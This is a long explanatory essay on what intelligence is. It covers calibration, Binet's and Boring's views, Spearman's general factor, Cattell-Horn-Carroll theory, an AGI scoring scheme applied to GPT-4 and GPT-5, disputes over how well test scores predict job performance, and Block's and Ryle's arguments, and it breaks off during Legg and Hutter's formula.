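# What intelligence means: right answers, good questions and calibrated confidence

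## Three answers to the question of what intelligence is

Intelligence, loosely defined, is being good at reasoning, learning, solving problems and coping with the unfamiliar. Psychologists test for it, and schools and employers use such tests to choose between people. Biologists look for it in animals, and engineers try to build it into machines, but none of these groups has an agreed definition. Some people mean the ability to get answers right. Others mean good judgement when the problem itself is unclear. Still others hold that nobody is fully intelligent without also knowing how far to trust their own answers. Three imaginary cases show how these views differ.

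The overconfident solver gets eighty of a hundred hard questions right but says she is 90% sure of every answer. The calibrated ignoramus faces a hundred yes-or-no questions on a subject he knows nothing about. He guesses, says he is 50% sure each time and gets about fifty right. Psychologists call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration. Of the answers a well-calibrated person gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The ignoramus is therefore better calibrated than the solver. The answerer who never asks, which could be a person or a machine, solves any problem it is given but never raises one itself. Given the plans of a bridge, it will work out the load but will not ask whether anyone needs a bridge there.

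Few people would call the ignoramus intelligent. He is honest about himself every time, but he is no help with the questions. The solver is harder to classify. She is right far more often than he is, but anyone who bets on her answers at her stated 90% confidence will lose money. Staking £9 to win £1 on each answer would be a fair bet if she were right nine times in ten. She is right eight times in ten, so a hundred such bets win £80 and lose £180. Her overconfidence could be a defect in her intelligence, or a different kind of defect in an intelligent person. The answerer beats everybody on any list of problems, but it would do nothing if left alone.

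### Right answers, judgement and self-assessment

The narrowest view is that intelligence is the ability to get answers right. The problems may be difficult and of many kinds, but someone has already stated them and other people can check the results. The natural way to measure this ability is a structured test, in which each problem comes with all the needed information and has one accepted answer. People who hold this view will rank the answerer who never asks at the top and the solver high. The ignoramus scores at chance. The solver's 90% confidence doesn't affect her rank, though it may be a fault of temperament, like vanity.

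A rival view is that intelligence is judging well under uncertainty. A woman whose elderly father has started to fall at home may not know what she is trying to achieve (his safety, his independence, her own sleep), which facts matter, or what the options are. She has to decide what the problem is before she can solve it, so choosing the question is part of the ability. Alfred Binet co-wrote the first useful intelligence test, but he called judgement the fundamental faculty in intelligence. On this view the answerer lacks something central, because somebody else must do part of its thinking for it. The solver may or may not be intelligent, because only evidence can settle whether getting eighty out of a hundred ready-made problems right goes with good judgement in a case like the woman's.

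The third view adds a requirement to either of the others: an intelligent thinker gets answers right, or judges well, and also knows how much to trust her own answers. People who accept it don't have to call the ignoramus intelligent, since he can assess his answers but has no good ones. The view does count against a solver who misjudges how reliable her answers are. If two people each get the same eighty questions right out of a hundred, and one estimates her score at 80% while the other estimates 90%, the first counts as more intelligent. Someone who could also pick out the twenty answers most likely to be wrong would rank higher still. An opponent can agree that these abilities are valuable but call them modesty, honesty or wisdom rather than intelligence.

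Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers some seventy published definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists. *Intelligence*, a 1996 report by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues for the American Psychological Association, describes how an editor asked two dozen prominent theorists to define intelligence and received two dozen somewhat different definitions.

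### What people mean, what tests measure, what we should mean

People who ask what intelligence is may be asking different questions. They may want to know what the word means in ordinary use, which we can find out by studying how people use it. They may want to know what trait a particular test measures, which takes experiments and statistics to answer. Or they may want to know what we should mean by the word, which depends on what we want it for. The philosopher Sally Haslanger draws a similar distinction in her work on race and gender. She argues that ordinary use settles what such a term refers to, that research has to discover what the thing is like, and that what we should mean by the term is a further question.

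It is easy to confuse these answers. Someone might argue that because test scores go with school grades, the tests measure intelligence, and so the solver's misplaced 90% confidence has nothing to do with how intelligent she is. This argument uses a finding about scores to support a claim about what the word "intelligent" means. People just as often make the opposite mistake, arguing that the tests must be no good because most people would not call a habitually overconfident person intelligent.

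*Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) gives some evidence of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Seventeen adults in New Haven, Connecticut, listed the behaviours of an ideally intelligent person, and thirty adults rated how characteristic each behaviour was. The forty highest-rated behaviours included being good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, being inquisitive, and knowing and acting within one's own physical and intellectual limits. So the everyday idea of an intelligent person has room for all three views.

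Acting within one's limits was also among the top forty characteristics of a wise person in Sternberg's study, and when he gave the same exercise to business professors, they treated knowing what one does and does not know as part of wisdom. Among the top characteristics of a creative person was a tendency *not* to know one's limitations. An opponent who wants to blame the solver's fault on a lack of wisdom rather than a lack of intelligence can therefore claim some support from ordinary speech, though not much, since the people in the study put self-knowledge under both headings.

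Several researchers think we can reasonably define intelligence in more than one way. Hunt (1995), a psychologist, writes that the various theories of intelligence are neither right nor wrong but useful for different purposes. Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition is objectively the correct one, but insist that some are clearer and more general than others. If they are right, anyone who proposes a definition should explain its purpose. A university with ten thousand applicants needs an inexpensive way to compare them, while a patient choosing a surgeon wants one who can tell when a case is beyond her ability. Some definitions are still unacceptable, since a person who defined intelligence as punctuality would be talking about something else.

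### Concept, trait and measure

Physical fitness is a useful comparison. The concept of fitness is people's idea of it, and they can disagree about whether it includes suppleness as well as stamina. The trait is how fit a particular body is, whether or not anyone has measured it. The measure is a number, such as a runner's time over 1,500 metres. Better shoes improve the runner's time but not the trait, and a new opinion about suppleness changes only the concept.

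Intelligence has the same three levels, but one word covers them all. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, whose definition Legg and Hutter include, used letters to distinguish some of them: intelligence A for the biology of the brain, B for its expression in real-life behaviour (along with everything that influences that expression), and C for performance on tests. Edwin Boring's much-quoted remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure treats the trait and its measure as the same thing. In their encyclopedia article *Intelligence*, Urbina and Dillon (2024) call that definition inadequate and complain that the public accepted it. They point out that an IQ is a score on a particular test, though many people have come to think of it as a complete and stable measure of intellectual capacity.

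One widely used children's test includes the question of how dogs and rabbits are alike, and the answer that earns the mark is that both are mammals. According to an article in The American Prospect on the work of the intelligence researcher James Flynn, a nineteenth-century American would have replied that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That reply is true and shows a grasp of how the world works, but it loses the mark because it does not sort the animals into an abstract category. The score cannot show whether the lost mark reflects less intelligence or only a different habit of mind.

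### The correlation coefficient

Most evidence about whether two abilities go together comes as a correlation coefficient, written *r*. Suppose five children take an arithmetic test and a vocabulary test, each marked out of 5.

| Child | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Cal | 3 | 1 |
| Dee | 4 | 5 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 |

The average on both tests is 3. Each child's product is their distance from the average on arithmetic times their distance from the average on vocabulary. Ada's is −2 × 0 = 0, Ben's is −1 × −1 = 1, Cal's is 0, and Dee's and Eve's are 2 each, for a total of 5. The squared distances add up to 10 for arithmetic and 10 for vocabulary. *r* is 5 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, which is .5. If the children had come in the same order on both tests, *r* would be 1, and if the order had been exactly reversed, it would be −1. An *r* of 0 means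 that the best straight-line guess from one score to the other is no help.

The square of *r* measures how much knowing one mark helps in predicting the other. Someone who knows only the average vocabulary mark will guess 3 for everybody, and the squared errors add up to 10. Someone who also knows the arithmetic marks, and uses the best straight line through the data, brings the total down to 7.5. That is a reduction of a quarter, which equals .5 squared. Neisser and colleagues put the correlation between IQ scores and school grades at about .50, so test scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in grades. Persistence, interest in school and much else account for the rest. With a correlation of that size, many people can rank quite differently on the two measures, as Cal did when he was average on one test and last on the other.

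A correlation *r* does not show what causes what. It also does not depend on the average level of either measure, so adding two marks to every child's vocabulary score would leave *r* at .5. People's confidence could therefore correlate perfectly with their accuracy even if every one of them was too confident.

Scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively, and psychologists call the single statistical factor that accounts for much of this pattern the general factor, or *g*. To compare the everyday idea of intelligence with the tests, another part of Sternberg's 1985 study had thirty adults describe themselves and take a non-verbal test of *g*. Sternberg calculated how closely each description resembled the laypeople's ideal, and this resemblance correlated with test scores at .48, which means that less than a quarter of the variation in one is predictable from the other.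 The sample is small (with thirty people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .15 to .7), and people may describe themselves too favourably. Laypeople's ideas of intelligence and wisdom were closer to each other, with ratings for the two correlating at .75 across 156 behaviours. Among philosophy professors, who rated a list of their own, the correlation was only .42.

Correlations can also show that a test is a poor measure. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, describes giving reasoning tests to 358 schoolchildren near Bagamoyo in Tanzania, before and after a five- to ten-minute lesson in the relevant skills. In a control group that had no lesson, scores on the two tests correlated at about .8. Among the children who had the lesson, the correlation was only about .3, and their later scores better predicted their performance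 on other mental tasks. Sternberg suggests that the children were unused to Western-style tests and that their first scores partly reflected this, which is more likely than a few minutes of teaching having greatly changed their underlying abilities.

### A village in Kenya

The same article describes children who would be judged differently under different views of intelligence. In Usenge, a village near Kisumu in Kenya, families treat many infections with herbal medicines, and children use their knowledge of these medicines about once a week, on themselves or others. Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children on how to recognise the medicines, where they come from, what they are for and how much to give. The children also took a test of abstract reasoning and vocabulary tests in English and Dholuo, their home language.

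Knowledge of the medicines did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary, so the children who knew most about the medicines tended to do worse on the word tests. The researchers, drawing on the observations of the team's anthropologists, attribute this to the fact that most children in the village leave school early and will live by farming. Families therefore put their effort into the knowledge that farming requires, and a child who spends time on one kind of learning has less for the other.

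Which children in Usenge count as intelligent depends on what intelligence means. An examiner who uses structured tests will pick those with large vocabularies, while someone who looks for children who handle their actual circumstances well may pick those who can treat a fever. Dholuo speakers divide the concept among four words: *rieko* (knowledge and skills), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). Only *rieko* refers directly to the sort of thing a school could test.

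A defender of the right-answers view can fairly reply that knowing the dose of a herb is something learned, that the herbal test had right answers too, and that nobody should expect memory for plants to track reasoning. Sternberg concedes that his test may look like a test of achievement, but he answers that children also learn vocabulary, and that every intelligence test measures expertise that someone has had the chance to develop. His answer works well against the vocabulary tests but is weaker against the reasoning test, because there it depends on his further claim that abstract reasoning is itself an acquired expertise. The examiner and the villager might also agree about every score and disagree only about which children to call intelligent, in which case part of their disagreement is just about how to use the word.

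Neither kind of test measures self-assessment. Suppose two girls in Usenge have the same score on the herbal medicines test. Each has a feverish brother, and neither can quite remember the dose. One names an amount as if she were sure of it. The other says she is not sure and asks her grandmother. People who count self-assessment as part of intelligence will call the second girl more intelligent. Others will say the girls are equally intelligent and the second is more careful.

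## Intelligence as getting answers right on tests

### Binet's scale and Boring's definition

Binet, who created the first practical intelligence test, thought intelligence was mainly good judgement rather than the ability to do well on tests. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), he wanted a way to find the Paris schoolchildren who needed special schools. He also called judgement good sense, practical sense or initiative, and wrote that "to judge well, to comprehend well, to reason well" were the essential activities of intelligence. He considered memory and the senses much less important. He pointed out that Helen Keller was deaf and blind but very intelligent, while a girl he was studying had a far better memory than his own but was severely backward.

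Binet designed his test to reflect this. An examiner saw each child away from other children, for at most twenty minutes, and gave ten or more short tasks, none requiring reading or writing. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes. Binet cared less about ordinary mistakes than about absurd ones, which he took as proof of poor judgement. He worded even his memory tests to tempt children into absurd replies.

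A few years later Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon described intelligent thinking as having three features: it keeps to a direction, it adapts means to an end, and it criticises itself. One of their tasks was to put the two halves of a cut-up rectangle back together. The child has to keep the target figure in mind, try different arrangements, and judge each result against the model. Binet's account of intelligence therefore included self-assessment, but his examiner marked the finished rectangle, so a child's self-criticism earned no marks unless it led to the right answer. Binet also admitted that his scale could only rank children, not measure their intelligence as a ruler measures length.

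By the early 1920s American psychologists had tested large numbers of soldiers, and newspapers were discussing the results. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring started from the testers' observations. People get very different scores, and trying harder on a second attempt changes a person's score little. Different tests put people in roughly the same order. Children improve with age but tend to keep their rank among other children. Nobody knew what explained these facts, so Boring proposed that psychologists begin by defining measurable intelligence as whatever ability gets people good scores on the tests.

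In his article, Boring offered his slogan that intelligence is what the tests test as a provisional definition, to last until research allowed a wider one, and he regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word. Out of context, the slogan sounds like a refusal to think. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a recent review of intelligence research, denies that the slogan was Boring's opinion at all. That goes a little too far, because he was still using the definition in the article's last paragraph.

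Boring wanted this definition mainly to stop people reading too much into scores. The army results had put the average "mental age" of American adults at about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring replied that only the ability the tests measure stops growing at around that age, while knowledge and skill presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and he explained that they had the skill the army needed but had probably taken longer to acquire it.

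### How psychologists extract a general factor

Boring's claim that different tests share a "common factor" drew on work by the British psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared people's ability to tell apart sounds, lights and weights with estimates of their intelligence. He found that the two were correlated and concluded that all intellectual performance draws partly on a single function. The review *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* reports that a general factor appears in almost all data sets, though the correlations vary a lot in size.

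Spearman's model treats a person's score on any test as the sum of two parts. One part comes from *g* and the other is specific to that test:

score = (loading × *g*) + specific part

All the quantities are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. The specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another, so two tests correlate only because of *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

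Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of .8, a pattern puzzle .7 and mental arithmetic .6. Vocabulary and the puzzle should then correlate at .8 × .7 = .56, vocabulary and arithmetic at .8 × .6 = .48, and the puzzle and arithmetic at .7 × .6 = .42. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for arithmetic. (Boring got this wrong. He read a correlation of 60 percent as meaning that a capacity was 60 percent intelligence.)

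A psychologist knows only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with the other two tests, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives .56 × .48 ÷ .42 = .64. This is the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is .8. The same step gives .7 and .6 for the others. Three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so checking the model requires a fourth test. If recalling strings of digits has a loading of .5, it should correlate with the other three at .40, .35 and .30. If its correlation with arithmetic is .45 instead of .30, the two tests have something in common besides *g*, perhaps the ability to hold numbers in mind, and the model needs a second, narrower factor. With dozens of tests, a computer finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once.

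The model also explains why an intelligence test contains many different tasks. The total of the first three scores correlates with *g* at .86, more than the best single test does, because the parts specific to each test partly cancel out. With ten tests, each with a loading of .7, the total would correlate with *g* at .95. Someone who happened not to know the words chosen for the vocabulary test would lose less on the total, because it includes nine other tests.

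### The hierarchy of abilities

Real data always look like the case with the unexpected .45, because some tests cluster more tightly than *g* alone would predict. Psychologists have spent a century mapping these clusters. The best-known map is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) sets out a current version with three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level has about eight broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and speed. The bottom level has more than eighty narrow abilities, such as deduction or knowing the meanings of words. *Giftedness* (2026), a review of theories of high ability, describes an updated version with sixteen broad abilities.

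Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, the top level of the theory that bears their names. According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, Horn held that *g* was a statistical abstraction with no ability or brain mechanism behind it. Carroll thought that *g* might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, but he left open whether it was "merely a mathematical artifact". Correlations between test scores can't easily settle the question, because they could come from one underlying cause or from abilities that help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary gets more out of reading, and reading gives her practice in reasoning.

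### A definition of artificial general intelligence

Researchers have also used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to define intelligence for machines. People use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for an AI system with the breadth of a human mind, but as AI systems master new tasks, people keep changing their view of what would qualify. To set a fixed standard, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They derive ten components from the theory's broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The results describe those two models, not what AI can do now.

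| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

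Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, economically valuable specialised know-how, and the combined expertise of all well-educated people. Their ten components also don't include choosing a good question or saying how sure one is of an answer. The closest is a requirement, under memory retrieval, not to make things up. A machine version of the overconfident solver would lose no marks for its misplaced 90% confidence.

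The AGI score also leaves out the general factor. Psychologists infer *g* from the way scores vary together across many people, whereas the AGI score is an average of one system's results. The difference matters less for people, since someone who is very good at mathematics is rarely unable to store new memories. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths hide a total failure, and proposes a family of averages that penalize low scores more. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Averaging over the whole range from harmonic to ordinary gives GPT-5 only 24% and GPT-4 7%.

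The objection is a good one, but the new numbers also depend on Fourati's choices. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on how tiny that number is. The human data don't show what a gifted mathematician with no long-term memory should score, because the theory describes people and hardly anyone has that combination of abilities.

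### What test scores predict

Defining intelligence by test scores is of interest mainly because the scores predict outcomes other than test scores. They correlate with school grades at about .50, and they also predict the level of job that people reach. In *General mental ability in the world of work*, Schmidt and Hunter (2004) argued that general mental ability predicts both job level and performance within a job better than any other trait does. Psychologists long relied on the same researchers' 1998 estimate of .51 for the correlation with job performance, which now looks too high, though they disagree by how much.

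The .51 is based on studies in which the US Employment Service tested workers and their supervisors rated them. For jobs of medium complexity, scores and ratings correlated at .28 on average. Hunter then made two corrections. The first was for unreliable ratings, because supervisors often disagree about the same worker and random error in the ratings lowers the correlation. Hunter put the reliability of the ratings at .60 and divided .28 by the square root of .60, which gives .36. The second correction was for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff all have similar scores, so the scores can't predict much about which of them work well, even if they would have predicted this very well among all the applicants. Hunter estimated that scores were spread one and a half times as widely among applicants as among employees, and correcting for this raised the figure to .51.

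Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the first correction but reject the second. In most of the studies the workers already had the job when they took the test, and in the others the employer never saw the scores, so nobody was hired because of them. Employers had chosen people in other ways, such as interviews, which substantially narrow the spread of test scores only if they pick out much the same people as the test would. The highest correlation the researchers could find between two different hiring methods was about .50. At that level, the spread among those hired is at least 90% of the spread among applicants, unless a firm hires fewer than one applicant in ten. Hunter's figure would require a correlation of .80 or higher. Leaving out the second correction, and combining the American studies with European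 and British ones, the researchers arrived at .31. By that estimate, test scores account for about a tenth of the variation in job performance (the square of the correlation) instead of a quarter.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reply, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, that the test's technical manual gives the spread of scores for every sample, and that Hunter used those data. Employees' scores were bunched together, whatever the cause. Selection by employers is only one possible cause, since people also get moved to other posts, resign, or drift into jobs that suit them. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that earlier reviews had found much the same correlations whether researchers tested applicants or current staff, which is hard to explain if only one group had a restricted range.

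Much of the dispute is about whom to compare the employees with. Hunter compared them with the whole working population, but people who apply for any one job are more alike than that population. Sackett himself found in 1994, with a co-author, that applicants' scores were on average only 10% less spread out than the population's, and both replies use this finding. Reducing Hunter's figure of one and a half by a tenth and applying the standard formula raises .36 to about .46. The critics are probably right that some correction is needed. Ones and Viswesvaran also object to the policy of making no correction without good information about applicants, because a deliberately cautious estimate is biased. But if the critics are right about the spread, we still need to explain why employees were so alike on a test their employers had not used, and the answer affects how large the correction should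 be.

More recent data suggest a weaker link. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of .22. Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen only a summary of an earlier version, suspected that recent researchers mostly publish on ability tests when they have a surprising result or a newer test to promote. The dispute continued in 2025 with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues' *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, which six of the critics co-wrote.

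The answer also depends on what counts as doing a job well. In another set of Hunter's data, which Cucina and Hayes (2023) revisit in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, test scores correlated at .49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carry out job tasks for an examiner, but at only .27 with supervisors' ratings. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction. Sackett and his colleagues object that hands-on tests show what people can do at their best, not what they usually do. Hands-on tests are also more like structured tests than ordinary work is, because someone else chooses the task and decides what counts as doing it properly, so some of what intelligence tests predict may be performance on other tests.

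A correlation of .31, or even .22, from a short, cheap test is still useful to an employer who has to choose among hundreds of strangers. But general ability is no longer the best predictor. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a summary for employers, gives correlations of .42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate faces the same planned questions, and .40 for tests of knowledge about the particular job. The job-knowledge figure is consistent with the view that intelligence is getting answers right, because those tests consist of questions with right answers, but it counts against the claim that *g* is the most important thing to know about a worker.

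### The case for the definition

Defining intelligence by test performance has three large advantages. The first is that it gives a measurement that stays much the same when someone else does the testing or repeats it a month later. A person who says that intelligence is really wisdom, or depth, should also give a way to tell who has more of it.

Second, test scores predict things outside the test, though less strongly than psychologists once thought. No rival definition has as much evidence behind it, and many have never produced a score that could be checked against school grades or job performance.

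It is also hard to talk one's way past a test. Binet worried that parents who wanted their child to stay in an ordinary school would swear that he understood everything, and that those who wanted a free place in an institution might even coach him to seem backward. When Binet asked three teachers to examine the same five children in their own way, they hardly agreed at all, and one gave two children different marks for the same reply because she had already decided which was brighter. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that professionals who replace standardised tests with their own impressions introduce more subjectivity and error. People can practise for tests and gain marks by guessing, but an examiner can detect and measure those effects more easily than a teacher's favouritism.

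### Is the definition circular?

Critics complain that this defines a trait by the instrument that measures it. If intelligence is whatever a test measures, the test cannot be wrong. It would make no sense to ask whether the question about dogs and rabbits is a good one, or to try to improve a test, because a changed test would just measure something different. Temperature is not defined as whatever a particular thermometer shows, since we can discover that a thermometer is faulty.

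Defenders reply that psychologists infer *g* from what many tests share, not from any one test, much as we might work out a room's temperature from a dozen thermometers, some of them bad. If a new test hardly correlates with the rest, its *g* loading will be low, and psychologists can call it a poor test of intelligence without contradicting themselves. They can also replace every question in a battery and still get nearly the same ranking of people. The charge of circularity can therefore be made against Boring's slogan, if we take it as his last word, but not against Spearman's method.

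That answers the simple form of the complaint but not a subtler one. A factor can only reflect what the tests in the pool have in common, and psychologists choose the pool. If they choose only structured tests, *g* will include whatever helps with structured tests in general. Part of that may be familiarity with such tests, as it seems to have been for the Tanzanian schoolchildren whose scores shifted after a few minutes' teaching. An ability that no test calls for, such as noticing that a problem needs solving, can't show up in the factor, so the tests can agree with one another and still measure intelligence inaccurately.

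Anyone who wants to keep the definition can add tests of judgement, of asking questions and of confidence, and then see whether they load on *g* like the others. But a low loading would not settle whether the new tests belong with the old ones. Some people would conclude that asking good questions is not part of intelligence, and others that the old tests had missed something. A defender of the definition would also have to say whether right answers are enough however a person or machine gets them, even by looking each one up in an enormous table.

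## Whether right answers are enough

### Block's machine

The best-known version of the enormous table comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a large and clever team that writes down every conversation two people could type in an hour, then keeps those in which at least one side talks sense throughout. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. The team loads the list into a very simple machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth.

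To keep the replies consistent, the team might write them all as one person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine's replies will then include her kind of jokes and flashes of her temper. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it will reply sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour.

He is attacking a definition that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block leaves them out and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This is a very strong version of the right-answers view, because it covers all the questions that someone might have asked as well as the ones on the exam paper. The argument against it goes like this:

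1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine with the list has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is something other than that capacity. Since the machine can match an intelligent speaker reply for reply, what it lacks must lie in how it produces the replies.

The argument's opening line only spells out the definition, so a critic has to show either that no machine could have the capacity or that this machine would be intelligent. Block also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than one's classmates. An examiner who ranks people by their test scores can accept his conclusion without throwing away any results, since everyone taking the test can think.

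### Whether the machine could exist

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations (10¹⁵ to the power of 100), far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

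Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition even if nobody has ever drawn one. But many people who hold the right-answers view would settle for the claim that, in our universe, only a thinker can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up. A physically impossible machine doesn't count against that claim.

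The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the definition could also require a system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Two pioneers of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid such an explosion. Block answers that this change concedes his point, because the definition would then mention how the system arrives at its replies.

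Block is right that a machine could hold a sensible conversation without thinking, by looking up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation. But a critic can concede this and still treat an hour of good conversation as strong evidence of thought, because the full list would not fit in the universe. Block expects that tricks could shrink the list a great deal, especially if the machine only has to talk as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. Nobody has shown how far the tricks could shrink the list before they amounted to thinking.

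Another objection is that the machine has nothing left to say when the hour is up. Block replies that the team could write a longer list for a test of any length, and that people run out of things to say too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years.

### Whose intelligence it is

Perhaps the machine's answers show plenty of intelligence, but it belongs to the people who wrote the list. Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that conversation and deserves the credit. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be different. Its intelligence would be its own even though its makers gave it those methods, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents brought her up.

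The intelligence of the people who wrote the list explains why the machine seems clever, but the definition still fails because it credits the machine. Block points out that an identical list could arise by cosmic accident, and the machine would be no brighter. He attributes its stupidity to the extreme simplicity of what it does, which is to match strings of words and copy out the next one.

Block uses a chess example to answer the suspicion that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, plays that on the first board, and continues in the same way. Every move is excellent, but we stop calling him a genius once we learn his method. So people already accept that good performance can mislead them about intelligence.

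*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This explanation requires the machine to talk differently from a person in some way, and Block designed the example to remove as many such differences as he could.

Block's account of what the machine lacks is the weaker part of his case. He doesn't insist that every thinker work as we do, and he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different mechanisms. He says only that the machine's processing lacks "richness", and wishes he could say more. Yet he also doubts that a computer would be intelligent if it imitated you by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and that calculation would be rich by any standard. If Block is right, at least one way of producing sensible replies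 involves no intelligence, but we still need to know which ways do.

### Acting intelligently without consulting a rule

One guess is that the machine lacks a stage of thinking before it speaks. On this view, an intelligent person first considers a rule or principle and then acts on it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that this view leads to an infinite regress.

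Suppose a cook seasons a soup intelligently only because she first consults a rule about salt. She knows many rules and has to choose one that suits this soup, which she could do well or stupidly. If choosing well means first consulting a rule about how to choose rules, then she has to choose that rule intelligently too, and so on without end, so she never seasons the soup. Some intelligent acts therefore don't require consulting a rule first. People can cook, argue or tell jokes well without being able to state the rules they follow.

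For Ryle, acting intelligently means doing one thing in a certain manner, not thinking first and then acting. An intelligent performer regulates what she does. She is ready to notice and correct her lapses, to repeat and improve on what worked, and to learn from other people's examples. A good clock keeps time and a well-trained circus seal gets its tricks right, but neither regulates what it does. One bull's-eye might be luck, so to find out whether someone can shoot, we watch what she does on the next few shots and when the wind changes.

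Ryle held that when we judge a performance intelligent we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not about hidden causes, and Block calls Ryle's book a direct attack on his own view. But Ryle's account also gives a reason to deny that Block's machine is intelligent, because the machine never checks a reply against anything. If a tired typist entered "nineteen" where the team meant "ninety", the machine will type "nineteen" whenever that conversation comes up. If you point out a mistake, it can reply as Aunt Bertha, say sorry and put the mistake right, but only because somebody else foresaw the need and put that conversation on the list.

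Ryle could say that he learned this without opening the machine, by asking what it would do if an entry were wrong. Block could answer that changing an entry changes the machine's insides, so Ryle now cares how it works after all. The readiness Ryle describes is close to self-assessment, although a person can catch her own slips without knowing how often she makes them.

### Reward in every computable environment

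Neither philosopher offers a way to measure intelligence, but Legg and Hutter, who gathered the seventy definitions, proposed a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They complain that standard intelligence tests are static. The tests set one-off problems and do not directly measure how well someone learns, so a person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may get a low score. They condense ten psychologists' definitions into the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

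An agent, in their sense, is anything that acts and receives signals in return. Nobody tells it the goal, because even a dog, which is fairly intelligent, learns little from an explanation. Instead the environment sends it a reward after each action, and the agent has to work out what earns more. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in the set E.

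- π (pi) is the agent, described completely by what it would do next after any possible history.
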